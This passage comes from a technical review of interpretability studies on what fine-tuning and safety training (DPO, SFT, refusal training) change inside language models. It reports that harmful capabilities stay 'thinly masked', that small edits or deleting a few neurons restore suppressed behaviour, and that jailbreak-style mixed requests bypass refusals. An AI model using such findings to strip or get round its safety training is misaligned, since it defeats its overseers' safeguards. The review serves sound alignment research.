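where $g$ is a small transformation such as adding 1. The old computation still runs, and something near the end of the network changes its result.

The researchers found similar behaviour in transformers with about 3 million weights that had learned to count through pretraining on five kinds of counting and indexing task. They varied how much practice at counting "b" a model got in pretraining. With enough practice, fine-tuning improved this ability, and the model then did well even on strings without the shortcut, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings had also lacked it. With very little practice, fine-tuning tended instead to add a wrapper around the model's ability to count "a".

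Wrappers were easy to remove. The researchers estimated how much deleting each neuron would help with the old task by multiplying its weights by their gradients, and ranked the neurons by this estimate. When fine-tuning used the smaller of two learning rates, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new ability. In a Tracr model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by more than 60%.

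They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. For comparison, they took a model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining and taught it to count "a" for the first time. This model already knew how to count, so a difference in learning speed should reflect how much of the specific skill of counting "a" the fine-tuned models had kept.

- Where pretraining had included plenty of practice at counting "b", the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 training steps.
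- Where it had included very little, the skill took about 3,000 steps to return.
- The comparison model needed 4,500 steps, and managed it only at the larger learning rate.

The models with little practice are the ones that learned wrappers, and their advantage over the comparison model is only about a third. Relearning speed is therefore weaker evidence for wrappers than the deletion experiment.

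To test more natural text, Jain and colleagues used language models with 91 million weights that write children's stories. The models learned in pretraining to include a plot twist on request, and fine-tuning then discouraged twists. One method removed all stories with twists from the training data and added requests for a twist to stories that had none. Afterwards, 12% of the model's stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen stories with twists. After both were trained for 30 steps on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories, so the gap may be four stories. Prediction error is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the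 control model.

In another experiment, any of three tokens could prompt the model to count "a". Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count "b" in response to one of these tokens. Afterward, the model failed to count "a" when given that token, but counted it perfectly when given either of the other two, provided that counting "b" had been common enough in pretraining. They treat this as a small-scale version of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.

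Whether the original mechanism survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the size of the training steps. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the Tracr model at their largest learning rate, reverse fine-tuning did not restore its ability to count "a". In a second Tracr task, which involves sorting letters, most of the learning rates they tried distorted the original sorting step. They apply their claim to fine-tuning with small steps, which is the usual practice.

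### Reasoning models and when to use a skill

Neither of these studies covers the training that has produced the largest recent gains in mathematics, which yields "thinking models" that write out a long line of reasoning before they answer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) compared nine thinking models with their base models.

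Fine-tuning may teach a model new reasoning steps, such as checking a result or splitting up a problem, or it may teach the model when to use steps it already had. The second possibility, in which pretraining supplies most of the ability, is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is about fine-tuning for style and helpfulness.

Their method is steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It differs from cross-model patching because no activation passes from one model to the other. The procedure has three stages:

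1. They average the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small network that describes each activation as a combination of a few recurring directions. They allow only 5 to 15 directions per model, and another language model labels them, for example as "Problem Decomposition".
2. They run the base model on the thinking model's text and find the tokens where it would have continued differently. For each category, they train a vector that makes the thinking model's token more likely when they add it to the base model's residual stream. A small extra network sets its strength.
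3. They let the base model write an answer while the thinking model reads along. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder picks a category from the thinking model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model.

If this hybrid solves nearly as many problems as the thinking model, the base model could already carry out most of the reasoning steps and mainly lacked the signal for when to take them. The measure is again the share of the performance gap between the base and thinking models that the hybrid closes.

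How much of the gap the hybrids closed depended on the type of training. Four of the thinking models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for good answers. The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average for these models. Four others are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they learned through SFT to imitate reasoning text from that much larger model. Venhoff and colleagues put the average for distilled models at 11%. Their detailed results average about 8% for these four, and reach 11% only when QwQ-32B is included, which was trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

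Three of the nine thinking models share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easier to compare:

| Thinking model | Training | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder) | Further MATH problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | about 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | about 23% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

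The percentages under the three benchmarks are shares of the gap between the base and thinking models that the hybrid closed. They fall as the problems get harder, even after pure reinforcement learning. On MATH500, the base model solved 61.1% of problems, the hybrid 81.8% and the thinking model 95.8%. Easier problems and the smallest models, where the gap was sometimes less than ten points, raise the 76% average considerably.

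Control experiments with two of the reinforcement learning pairs show that the gains depend on which steering vectors are applied and when. The complete method closed about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing a random category at each step reduced this to 20–28%, and random vectors made the base model worse than it was without steering. Steering at random moments also hurt the smaller model, but the 32B model still closed 28% of the gap, so timing is only part of what the hybrid adds, at least for that model.

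Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. The thinking models were told to work step by step and to mark their final answer, but the base model and the hybrid were given only the question. Venhoff and colleagues did this on purpose, so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the steering. But steering could then also raise the score by getting the base model to state an answer clearly. In the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero pair, the category "Answer Declarations" accounts for 28–32% of the steered tokens.

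It is also hard to tell whether a trained vector triggers an ability or supplies part of it. The researchers trained the vectors on nearly 10,000 questions to reproduce the thinking model's words, which is a very small form of fine-tuning. They cite another group's finding that rank-1 LoRA additions, the smallest possible, recover 73–90% of reasoning performance. The hybrid's success shows that small, well-timed changes let a base model solve many more problems. Changes that small probably rely on abilities the model already has, but some of the skill could still be in the vectors.

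Venhoff and colleagues suggest that imitating a stronger model teaches distilled models reasoning steps that their base models did not have. The larger distilled models close more of the gap than the smaller ones, which the researchers take as a sign that larger base models already have more of those steps. But they accept that the low scores may come from how they trained the vectors. A distilled model might still use its base model's abilities in a way that one fixed direction per category cannot reproduce.

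## The case that safety training bypasses harmful capabilities

Developers fine-tune a model on arithmetic or reasoning to improve its abilities, but they use safety training to stop it from producing text that it is able to produce. The best-known evidence on what happens to the unwanted ability comes from the experiment in which GPT-2 medium stopped continuing "Holy" with a swear word. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had left the model's capabilities "not removed, but rather bypassed". Later experiments support the claim that the capabilities remain more strongly than the claim that they are bypassed.

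### Direct preference optimization

Lee and colleagues trained the model with DPO. Each training example has a prompt $w$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected continuation $y_-$. DPO also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}\right)\right]$$

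Here $\pi_\theta$ is a probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability under the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This study set $\beta$ to 0.1.

Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of a continuation. At the start, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.693$. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred continuation and halves that of the rejected one, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

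Because of the reference model, the loss depends on how much the probabilities have changed, whatever they were originally. As the gap between the two fractions grows, $\sigma$ approaches 1 and the example has less effect on the weights. With a larger $\beta$, this happens at a smaller gap, which keeps the model closer to the reference. But the loss depends only on the gap, so it stays the same if both continuations become half as likely. The reference model therefore discourages large changes without ruling them out.

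### Finding toxicity in GPT-2

Before training the model, Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic text. They began with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They ran 561,808 comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, through the model and averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment's tokens. They trained the probe on 90% of the comments, and it classified 94% of the rest correctly. The probe is a single vector, so it also gives a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to toxicity. The tokens closest to this direction are nearly all swear words and slurs.

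They then compared the direction with the value vector of every MLP neuron and kept the 128 closest. These neurons seem to handle different kinds of toxicity, judging by the tokens they promote. For example, neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words, while neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

To check that the direction affects what the model writes, they subtracted it from the residual stream in the last layer during generation. They used 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic continuations from language models and scored the results with Perspective API, an automated service. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting only the value vector of neuron 770 lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to about 23.5 in both cases.

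### What the training changed

The training pairs started from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's normal output. Lee and colleagues generated the rejected one with PPLM, a technique that pushes a model's activations towards a chosen attribute, in this case toxicity, as it writes. They made 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after about 6,700. Its toxicity on the 1,199 prompts had fallen to 0.208, and its perplexity was 23.34.

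Subtracting the probe direction had already lowered the score by 0.208, 85% of the 0.245 reduction from DPO, with about the same effect on perplexity. The training data may partly explain this similarity. PPLM needs a classifier to identify toxic text, and Lee and colleagues used their probe. The model therefore learned to avoid text that the probe had helped to create, so we would expect its activations to move away from the probe's direction. The preferred continuations were also GPT-2's own, so the model didn't have to learn to write anything new.

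Training hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights in the trained model, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Yet the toxic neurons had lower activations on the toxic prompts than before training. Since their key vectors had stayed almost the same, the incoming vector $x$ must have changed.

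Lee and colleagues suspect that the weights changed so little, and in so many places, because RLHF methods penalise a model for drifting from its original version. DPO applies this penalty through its reference model. They contrast their result with small counting models, where fine-tuning without such a penalty produced wrappers. Their training settings may also be part of the explanation, since a learning rate of one millionth and only about 1,700 updates would keep the weights from moving far under almost any loss.

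### How small changes add up to an offset

Take neuron 770 in layer 19, and call its key vector $k$. Lee and colleagues call the set of vectors that make it fire its activation region. They compared the residual stream just before the layer's MLP in the two models and found that the difference, $\delta$, was similar from prompt to prompt. The neuron's input therefore changes from $x \cdot k$ to

$$(x + \delta) \cdot k = x \cdot k + \delta \cdot k$$

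If $\delta \cdot k$ is negative, the neuron fires less or not at all. Lee and colleagues describe $\delta$ as an offset that takes the residual stream around the toxic regions.

To find out where the offset comes from, they compared it with the change in every value vector in the earlier layers. They expected these changes to point the same way as $\delta$. Most of those in the layers just before layer 19 pointed the opposite way.

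This happens because GPT-2's neurons use GeLU for $\sigma$. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ sets negative inputs to zero, but GeLU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An input of 3 gives almost 3, and an input of −1 gives about −0.16. A neuron that seems inactive therefore still has a small negative activation, and it adds its value vector to the stream with the sign reversed. If training moves that value vector away from $\delta$, the neuron's contribution to the stream shifts slightly towards $\delta$.

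For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training moves its value vector by 0.001 in the direction opposite to $\delta$. Its contribution changes by

$$-0.1 \times -0.001 = 0.0001$$

in the direction of $\delta$. This is tiny, but GPT-2 medium has 77,824 neurons in the layers before layer 19. If half of them changed in this way, the total shift would be about 3.9.

The reversed direction surprised Lee and colleagues, but it follows from how gradient descent works. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output. Because neuron $i$ contributes $m_i v_i$ to this output, one training step of size $\eta$ changes its value vector by $-\eta\, m_i\, g$. On the same input, the neuron's contribution then changes by

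$$m_i \times (-\eta\, m_i\, g) = -\eta\, m_i^2\, g$$

The square is never negative, so each neuron's contribution moves in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the sign of its activation. When the activation is negative, the neuron's value vector moves in the opposite direction. The same pattern should therefore appear in a GeLU network after many kinds of fine-tuning, so it is not specific to safety training.

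The published version of the study adds Llama-2-7B, where the route was different. Like most newer models, Llama 2 scales each value vector by the product of two numbers:

$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)$$

The first factor acts as a gate, so if it is close to zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever the second factor is. DPO lowered Llama 2's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, and both factors fell for its most toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues did not find the opposing shifts in earlier value vectors that they had seen in GPT-2. In both models, the toxic value vectors remain but have less influence.

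All this evidence comes from comparing the weights and activations of two models, and from subtracting vectors within one model. Lee and colleagues did not patch activations from one model into the other. They showed that the toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but not how much of the fall in toxicity this causes. With a small edit to the DPO-trained GPT-2, they raised its toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above the original.

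### Patching the toxic neurons

If DPO works by reducing the activations of the toxic neurons, patching those lower activations into the original GPT-2 should remove most of its toxicity. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Lee's models and prompts.

Yang and colleagues first set the toxic neurons' activations to zero, which should go further than DPO does. Switching off the 200 most toxic neurons lowered toxicity only from 0.453 to 0.405, and switching off 1,000 lowered it only to 0.436. Many of these neurons have small negative activations, so they push slightly against toxicity, and setting them to zero removes that push. When the researchers left such neurons alone and switched off 1,000 with positive activations, toxicity fell to 0.320. This was still well above DPO's 0.208, and perplexity rose to 30.

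They then patched every toxic neuron whose positive activation had fallen during DPO, setting it to its level in the trained model. Toxicity fell to 0.335, which gives a recovery score of

$$\frac{0.335 - 0.453}{0.208 - 0.453} \approx 0.48$$

About half of DPO's effect therefore appeared without any change to the other neurons, and Yang and colleagues looked for the rest by measuring how much each neuron adds along the probe's direction, before and after training. With $u$ for that direction, scaled to length 1, the reduction due to neuron $i$ is

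$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{base}} v_i^{\text{base}} - m_i^{\text{DPO}} v_i^{\text{DPO}}\right) \cdot u$$

More than half of all neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$, and their reductions in toxicity added up to 48.0. The remaining neurons became more toxic and cancelled most of this, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. DPO seems to have made many small changes, a lot of which offset each other.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points towards the probe's direction (toxic) or away from it (anti-toxic), and whether its activation is positive or negative.

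| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Effect before DPO | Change during DPO | Share of the 48.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Adds toxicity | Less positive | 31.8% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Adds toxicity | Less negative | 37.3% |
| Toxic | Negative | Counters toxicity | More negative | 30.9% together with the row below |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Counters toxicity | More positive | |

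The first row is the group Lee and colleagues had in mind, and Yang and colleagues use its 31.8% to argue that the earlier explanation is incomplete. The last two rows show that DPO also strengthens signals against toxicity. Some anti-toxic value vectors are nearly the negatives of toxic ones, so reversing their sign gives a vector that promotes swear words.

The 31.8% is a share of the gross reduction of 48.0, before subtracting the increase from neurons that became more toxic. It comes to about 15.3, twice the net reduction. It also measures movement along the probe's direction, not toxicity in the text. When Yang and colleagues patched the same group and measured toxicity in the text, its share was 48%. The group includes every neuron whose value vector points even slightly towards toxicity, so it is far larger than the set of 128 Lee and colleagues picked out. *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough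 to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), another workshop version of the study, puts the share at 4.9%, again from projections onto a probe.

### Four models instead of one

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) relies on patching for its main result and extends it to three larger models. Andrew Lee, first author on the original study, is a co-author. The team trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on Lee's toxic and non-toxic pairs, then patched activations from each trained model into its base model. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a different classifier, so the GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier ones.

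They defined toxic neurons more narrowly this time. One set contains only neurons with a toxic word among their ten closest tokens (59 neurons in GPT-2 and three in Gemma). The other contains the 256 neurons closest to the probe. The table gives recovery scores calculated from their results.

| Neurons patched into the base model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
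| Those with toxic words among their closest tokens | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| The 256 closest to the probe | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| All toxic neurons with positive activations that became less toxic | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus anti-toxic neurons with negative activations | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus toxic neurons with negative activations | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
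| All four groups | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.17 |

The first two rows are strong evidence against the idea that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons. Even in GPT-2, where the idea originated, this suppression explains no more than a quarter of DPO's effect, and in Llama and Gemma it explains almost none.

The rows for the four groups are of limited use as evidence because the groups contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity during DPO, between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons, and leave out those that moved towards it. Patching them was always likely to reduce toxicity. A patch can even beat DPO, because DPO also includes the changes towards toxicity. The result does confirm that movement along the probe's direction predicts how toxic the text will be. Yang and colleagues also patched the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, and this made the models more toxic.

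The table can't show how much each group matters on its own, because the researchers added the groups in a fixed order. In Llama, the last group added, anti-toxic neurons with positive activations, raised the score from 0.41 to 0.85, but it might have raised it much less if added first. The effects don't simply add up. In Mistral, patching 256 neurons scored 0.16, while patching roughly 70,000 toxic neurons with positive activations scored 0.02.

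Yang and colleagues' method also differs from strict cross-model patching, where the donor reads the same text as the recipient. They gave each neuron one fixed value, its average in the trained model over all 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens. In the first version of the study, they accept that prompt-specific values would imitate DPO better, but say these would have taken too much computation. A fixed value also stops a neuron from responding to the text, so some of the effect could come from freezing half the network's neurons rather than from what DPO did to them. Freezing the same neurons at their average from *before* DPO would separate these two effects.

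Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without using the DPO-trained model. In each group of neurons, they took the 55% most closely aligned with or against the probe, and changed each activation in the base model by 1% of its size, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences then shared fewer words with the real articles. Replacing the probe with a direction computed from the vectors for five offensive words and five friendly ones worked nearly as well in most cases. Small, widespread changes are therefore enough to suppress toxicity, but this experiment can't show whether DPO suppresses it in the same way.

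Both the patching and the editing depend on a single direction for toxicity. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, each for a different kind of toxic language, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another. The division into four groups may therefore reflect the choice of probe as much as the model.

### What is left of "bypassed, not removed"

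The claim that DPO does not remove the capability has held up. Yang and colleagues found that value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO in all four models, and they describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". Nearly unchanged weights don't prove this, because equally small changes were enough to alter the model's behaviour. The return of toxicity after a small edit is better evidence. Yang and colleagues object to using it as proof of how DPO works, because the edit gives the toxic neurons far more influence than they had before DPO. But it still shows that the neurons can produce toxic text.

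"Bypassed" now needs a looser meaning. Lee and colleagues pictured the residual stream going around the regions where toxic neurons fire, so that the neurons stay silent and no longer promote toxic words. Both groups agree that DPO shifts the residual stream through many small changes. But if silencing the toxic neurons accounts for so little, most of the shift must lower toxicity in some other way. It may directly lower the scores of toxic words at the output. Lee's subtraction experiment shows that this can work, because subtracting the probe's direction at the last layer alone achieved 85% of DPO's reduction, after the toxic neurons in layers 12 to 19 had already fired.

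The evidence on DPO also comes from one kind of training data, and safety training may not always have such spread-out effects. Chen and colleagues trace safer answers in other models to a small share of neurons.

### Separating unsafe requests from safe ones

Avoiding toxic words is simpler than refusing harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful depends on both the task and its object. A chat model should help design a bicycle but refuse to help design a bomb, though it can still explain the history of bombs. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how small changes to the weights can enable a model to make this distinction.

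The researchers built an artificial language in which each request combines tasks with a string of text. A task is a fixed rule that replaces each token with another, and whether a request is safe depends on the combination of task and text. A small GPT-style model first learned to carry out all the requests, so the base model in this study is instruction-tuned. Safety training then taught it to answer unsafe requests with a single "null" token, which stands for a refusal. The researchers compared three safety training methods, which were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning. Unlearning trains the model on the refusal while making the unsafe answer less likely.

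Their analysis centres on the first matrix of an MLP, whose rows are the neurons' key vectors. If $W$ is this matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ is the change, the new output for an incoming vector $a$ is

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a$$

The second term is all that safety training adds in this matrix. In the model's last layer, it was close to zero for safe requests and much larger for unsafe ones, especially after DPO. Safety training therefore left the layer's processing of safe requests almost unchanged and added to its processing of unsafe ones.

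Jain and colleagues also found that the vectors $\Delta W$ adds to the output point mostly in directions that $W$ could not produce. Some of this is expected because, in a standard GPT, $W$ maps each vector to one with four times as many dimensions, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the output space. But the effect was much stronger than in a model they had fine-tuned in the usual way to follow instructions, which suggests that safety training adds something distinct.

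As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe requests form separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. Stronger training methods push the clusters further apart. The unsafe cluster also becomes flatter, with a single direction accounting for about 62% of its spread, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. The clusters are weaker evidence of a mechanism than the weight changes are, because a model that gives the same one-word answer to every unsafe request will have similar activations for those requests near its output, no matter how it recognises them.

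This study did not patch activations across models either. Its main causal test changes the weights, by replacing $W$ with

$$W + \alpha\, \Delta W$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the model before safety training, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the model after it. Raising $\alpha$ moved the clusters apart and had little effect on safe requests. Raising it above 1 made the model trained with supervised fine-tuning harder to trick into answering unsafe requests, while it still handled safe ones well. This supports the claim that $\Delta W$ causes the refusals and acts mainly on unsafe inputs.

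If refusal depends on $\Delta W$ responding to a request, the model should answer an unsafe request that $\Delta W$ does not respond to. Jain and colleagues tested this with imitations of jailbreaks. The most successful kind mixed features of safe and unsafe requests, and worked 97.2% of the time against a model trained with DPO. $\Delta W$ had about as little effect on these requests as on safe ones, and the model processed them with the abilities it had before safety training. The researchers analysed only successful attacks, so we would expect some resemblance to safe requests. But the success of these attacks still shows that the model could carry out the unsafe tasks.

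They ran some of the same comparisons on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English, and again found separate clusters in the chat versions. Unlike the pretrained models, the chat models had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the differences can't all be due to safety training. The results from the artificial language are therefore better evidence for what $\Delta W$ does.

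In that setting, safety training leaves the old capability in place and adds a small computation that responds to unsafe requests. The bypass is therefore partly something new the model has learned, which neither Lee's offset nor Yang's four groups require.

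## Moving safe behaviour and refusal between models

If safety training adds only a small computation to a model, copying a small set of activations from the trained model into the untrained one should make the untrained model safer. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and recovered most of the effect of DPO by patching 20,000 neurons in each. Attempts to transfer a single refusal direction between models have had more mixed results.

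### Ranking neurons by how much they changed

Chen and colleagues trained each model in two stages. They first used SFT on conversations between people and chatbots to teach it to follow instructions, then used DPO on pairs of more and less harmful answers to make it safer. The base model for the safety training, which they call the SFT model, is therefore already instruction-tuned.

To find the neurons that DPO had affected, they had the SFT model answer 200 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. They then ran both models on the resulting text and gave each neuron a change score, the root mean square difference between its activations in the two models:

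$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(m_{i,t}^{\text{SFT}} - m_{i,t}^{\text{DPO}}\right)^2}$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when the model is about to write token $t$ of an answer, and $N$ is about 40,000. Because the differences are squared, the score is higher for neurons that change a lot on a few tokens. For example, a neuron whose activation differs by 0.3 on one token in ten, and not at all on the rest, scores about 0.095, while a neuron that differs by 0.03 on every token has the same average difference but scores 0.03.

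Few neurons changed much. In Llama 2, 876 of roughly 350,000 had a change score above 0.1. A neuron with a high score may have nothing to do with safety, since DPO may also have changed the length or tone of the answers. Chen and colleagues therefore patched the highest-scoring neurons and measured how safe the answers became. They used dynamic activation patching, which takes fresh activations from the donor model for every new token.

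### How much safety 20,000 neurons carry

A separate model scored each answer, with lower scores meaning safer answers. A list of pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4, and a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. The scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4's ratings of how harmless the answers were (the correlation was −0.77, negative because GPT-4 gave safer answers higher ratings).

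The 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The table shows the average cost on two sets of harmful prompts, Beavertails and HarmBench, and recovery scores calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Prompts | SFT model | SFT model, patched | DPO model | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Beavertails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 1.02 |
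| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | Beavertails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-7B | Beavertails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-7B | HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 0.71 |

Chen and colleagues report that the patch recovers over 90% of DPO's safety. On Beavertails, this is true of all three models if recovery is measured as a percentage of the DPO model's score. But by that measure, Gemma's SFT model already has 60% of DPO's safety before patching. As a percentage of the gap between the SFT and DPO models, recovery ranges from 67% to 104% across the three models and four sets of prompts. This is still a large effect for so few neurons, and it did little harm to the models' predictions of ordinary text, as Llama 2's perplexity stayed at 5.4 and the other two models' rose by 0.1.

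They also patched the same neurons into the pretrained models, which had not learned to follow instructions. In Llama 2, the cost on Beavertails fell from 2.2 to −7.2, about two-thirds of the way to the DPO model's cost, and the other two models had similar results. Patching was unlikely to close the whole gap, because the gap includes the effect of SFT and the ranking had selected neurons that DPO changed.

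As a control, the researchers patched random sets of 20,000 neurons, with the same number in each layer as before, and found no effect on safety. The original effect therefore depends on which neurons are patched. This control is easy to pass, though, because DPO hardly changed most neurons, so patching them replaces their activations with nearly identical ones. The researchers also patched successive blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect shrank quickly. This shows that the effect of patching a neuron on safety depends on how much DPO changed it.

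Neither control separates safety from whatever else DPO changed, but a further experiment comes closer. The researchers ranked neurons by their activations on prompts about safety, helpfulness or reasoning, and the neurons selected using the safety prompts did most to make answers safer. The ranking was also stable, as five training runs with different random seeds gave sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

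The revised version of the study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, keeps the estimate that about 5% of neurons are safety neurons, but the figure depends on what counts as one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for neurons that are consistently crucial when a model handles harmful requests, and put the share below 1%. Their method of training these neurons lowered a harmfulness score for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B from 65.5 to 2.0.

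The number of neurons in a successful patch can also understate how widely training changed the model. In Llama 2 and Mistral, most of the 20,000 neurons are in the later layers, so part of the patch's effect may come from earlier parts of the donor, as with the value fetchers that Prakash and colleagues copied from Goat into Llama. Swapping in the trained weights of only these neurons would test whether the change itself is limited to so few neurons.

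### What the training method rules out

Such a swap would be simple here, because Chen and colleagues trained their models with (IA)³, a method that only rescales activations. Each neuron gets one trainable number $s_i$, and the layer's output becomes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i s_i\, m_i\, v_i$$

Everything else stays frozen, which leaves 352,256 trainable parameters in Llama 2, about 0.005% of the model's weights. This helps with patching because every neuron keeps its key and value vectors, so a copied activation means the same thing in both models.

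The disadvantage is that the safety training could act only through MLP neurons. It could not change the neurons' value vectors or how attention heads move information. Swapping every neuron would therefore turn the SFT model into the DPO model exactly, so the only open question was how few neurons would be enough. Ordinary fine-tuning can change both the value vectors and the attention heads, and a swap of neuron activations could miss those changes.

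Chen and colleagues say they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their results. They cite Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO hardly changed the weights of toxic neurons in GPT-2. Their own method was also strong enough to produce fairly safe models. Llama 2 reached −11.8 on Beavertails, compared with −14.0 for Meta's chat version.

They conclude that safety neurons are common in pretrained models and that safety training uses them. But (IA)³ can't create neurons or give them new roles, so any safety it produced had to come from neurons that were already there. The experiment shows that rescaling existing neurons can make a model much safer, but not that ordinary safety training works this way.

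The neurons also have no obvious connection to safety. The value vectors of Llama 2's highest-ranked neurons promote words about food, conjunctions or closing brackets, unlike the toxic value vectors in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues say they have found which neurons matter but not how those neurons make answers safer.

### The same neurons for safety and helpfulness

The researchers also applied DPO to datasets for other goals and ranked the neurons each time. In Llama 2, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were similar, while those for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to these two. The neurons that change most in safety training are therefore not specific to safety.

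Chen and colleagues patched about 15,000 of the shared neurons between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness to see what those neurons do. The donor and the recipient were both fine-tuned from the same model. The table shows how the patch changed the recipient's answers. Helpfulness scores come from another scoring model, and higher is better.

| Model | Donor | Recipient | Change in cost | Change in helpfulness |
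|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpful | Safe | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Safe | Helpful | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful | Safe | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe | Helpful | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpful | Safe | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Safe | Helpful | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In every case, the recipient became more like the donor. Based on this, Chen and colleagues suggest that safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons, which would explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training. The patches show that these neurons influence both qualities, but not that the conflict is unavoidable. Copying activations from a less helpful model would probably make the recipient less helpful even if other activations could serve both goals.

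In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from activations at the end of the prompt whether Llama 2's answer would be harmful. It was right 79.4% of the time with 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8% with 1,500 random neurons. Information about harm is apparently spread throughout the network, so the safety neurons differ from the others in their effect on the answer.

### Facts, truthfulness and refusal

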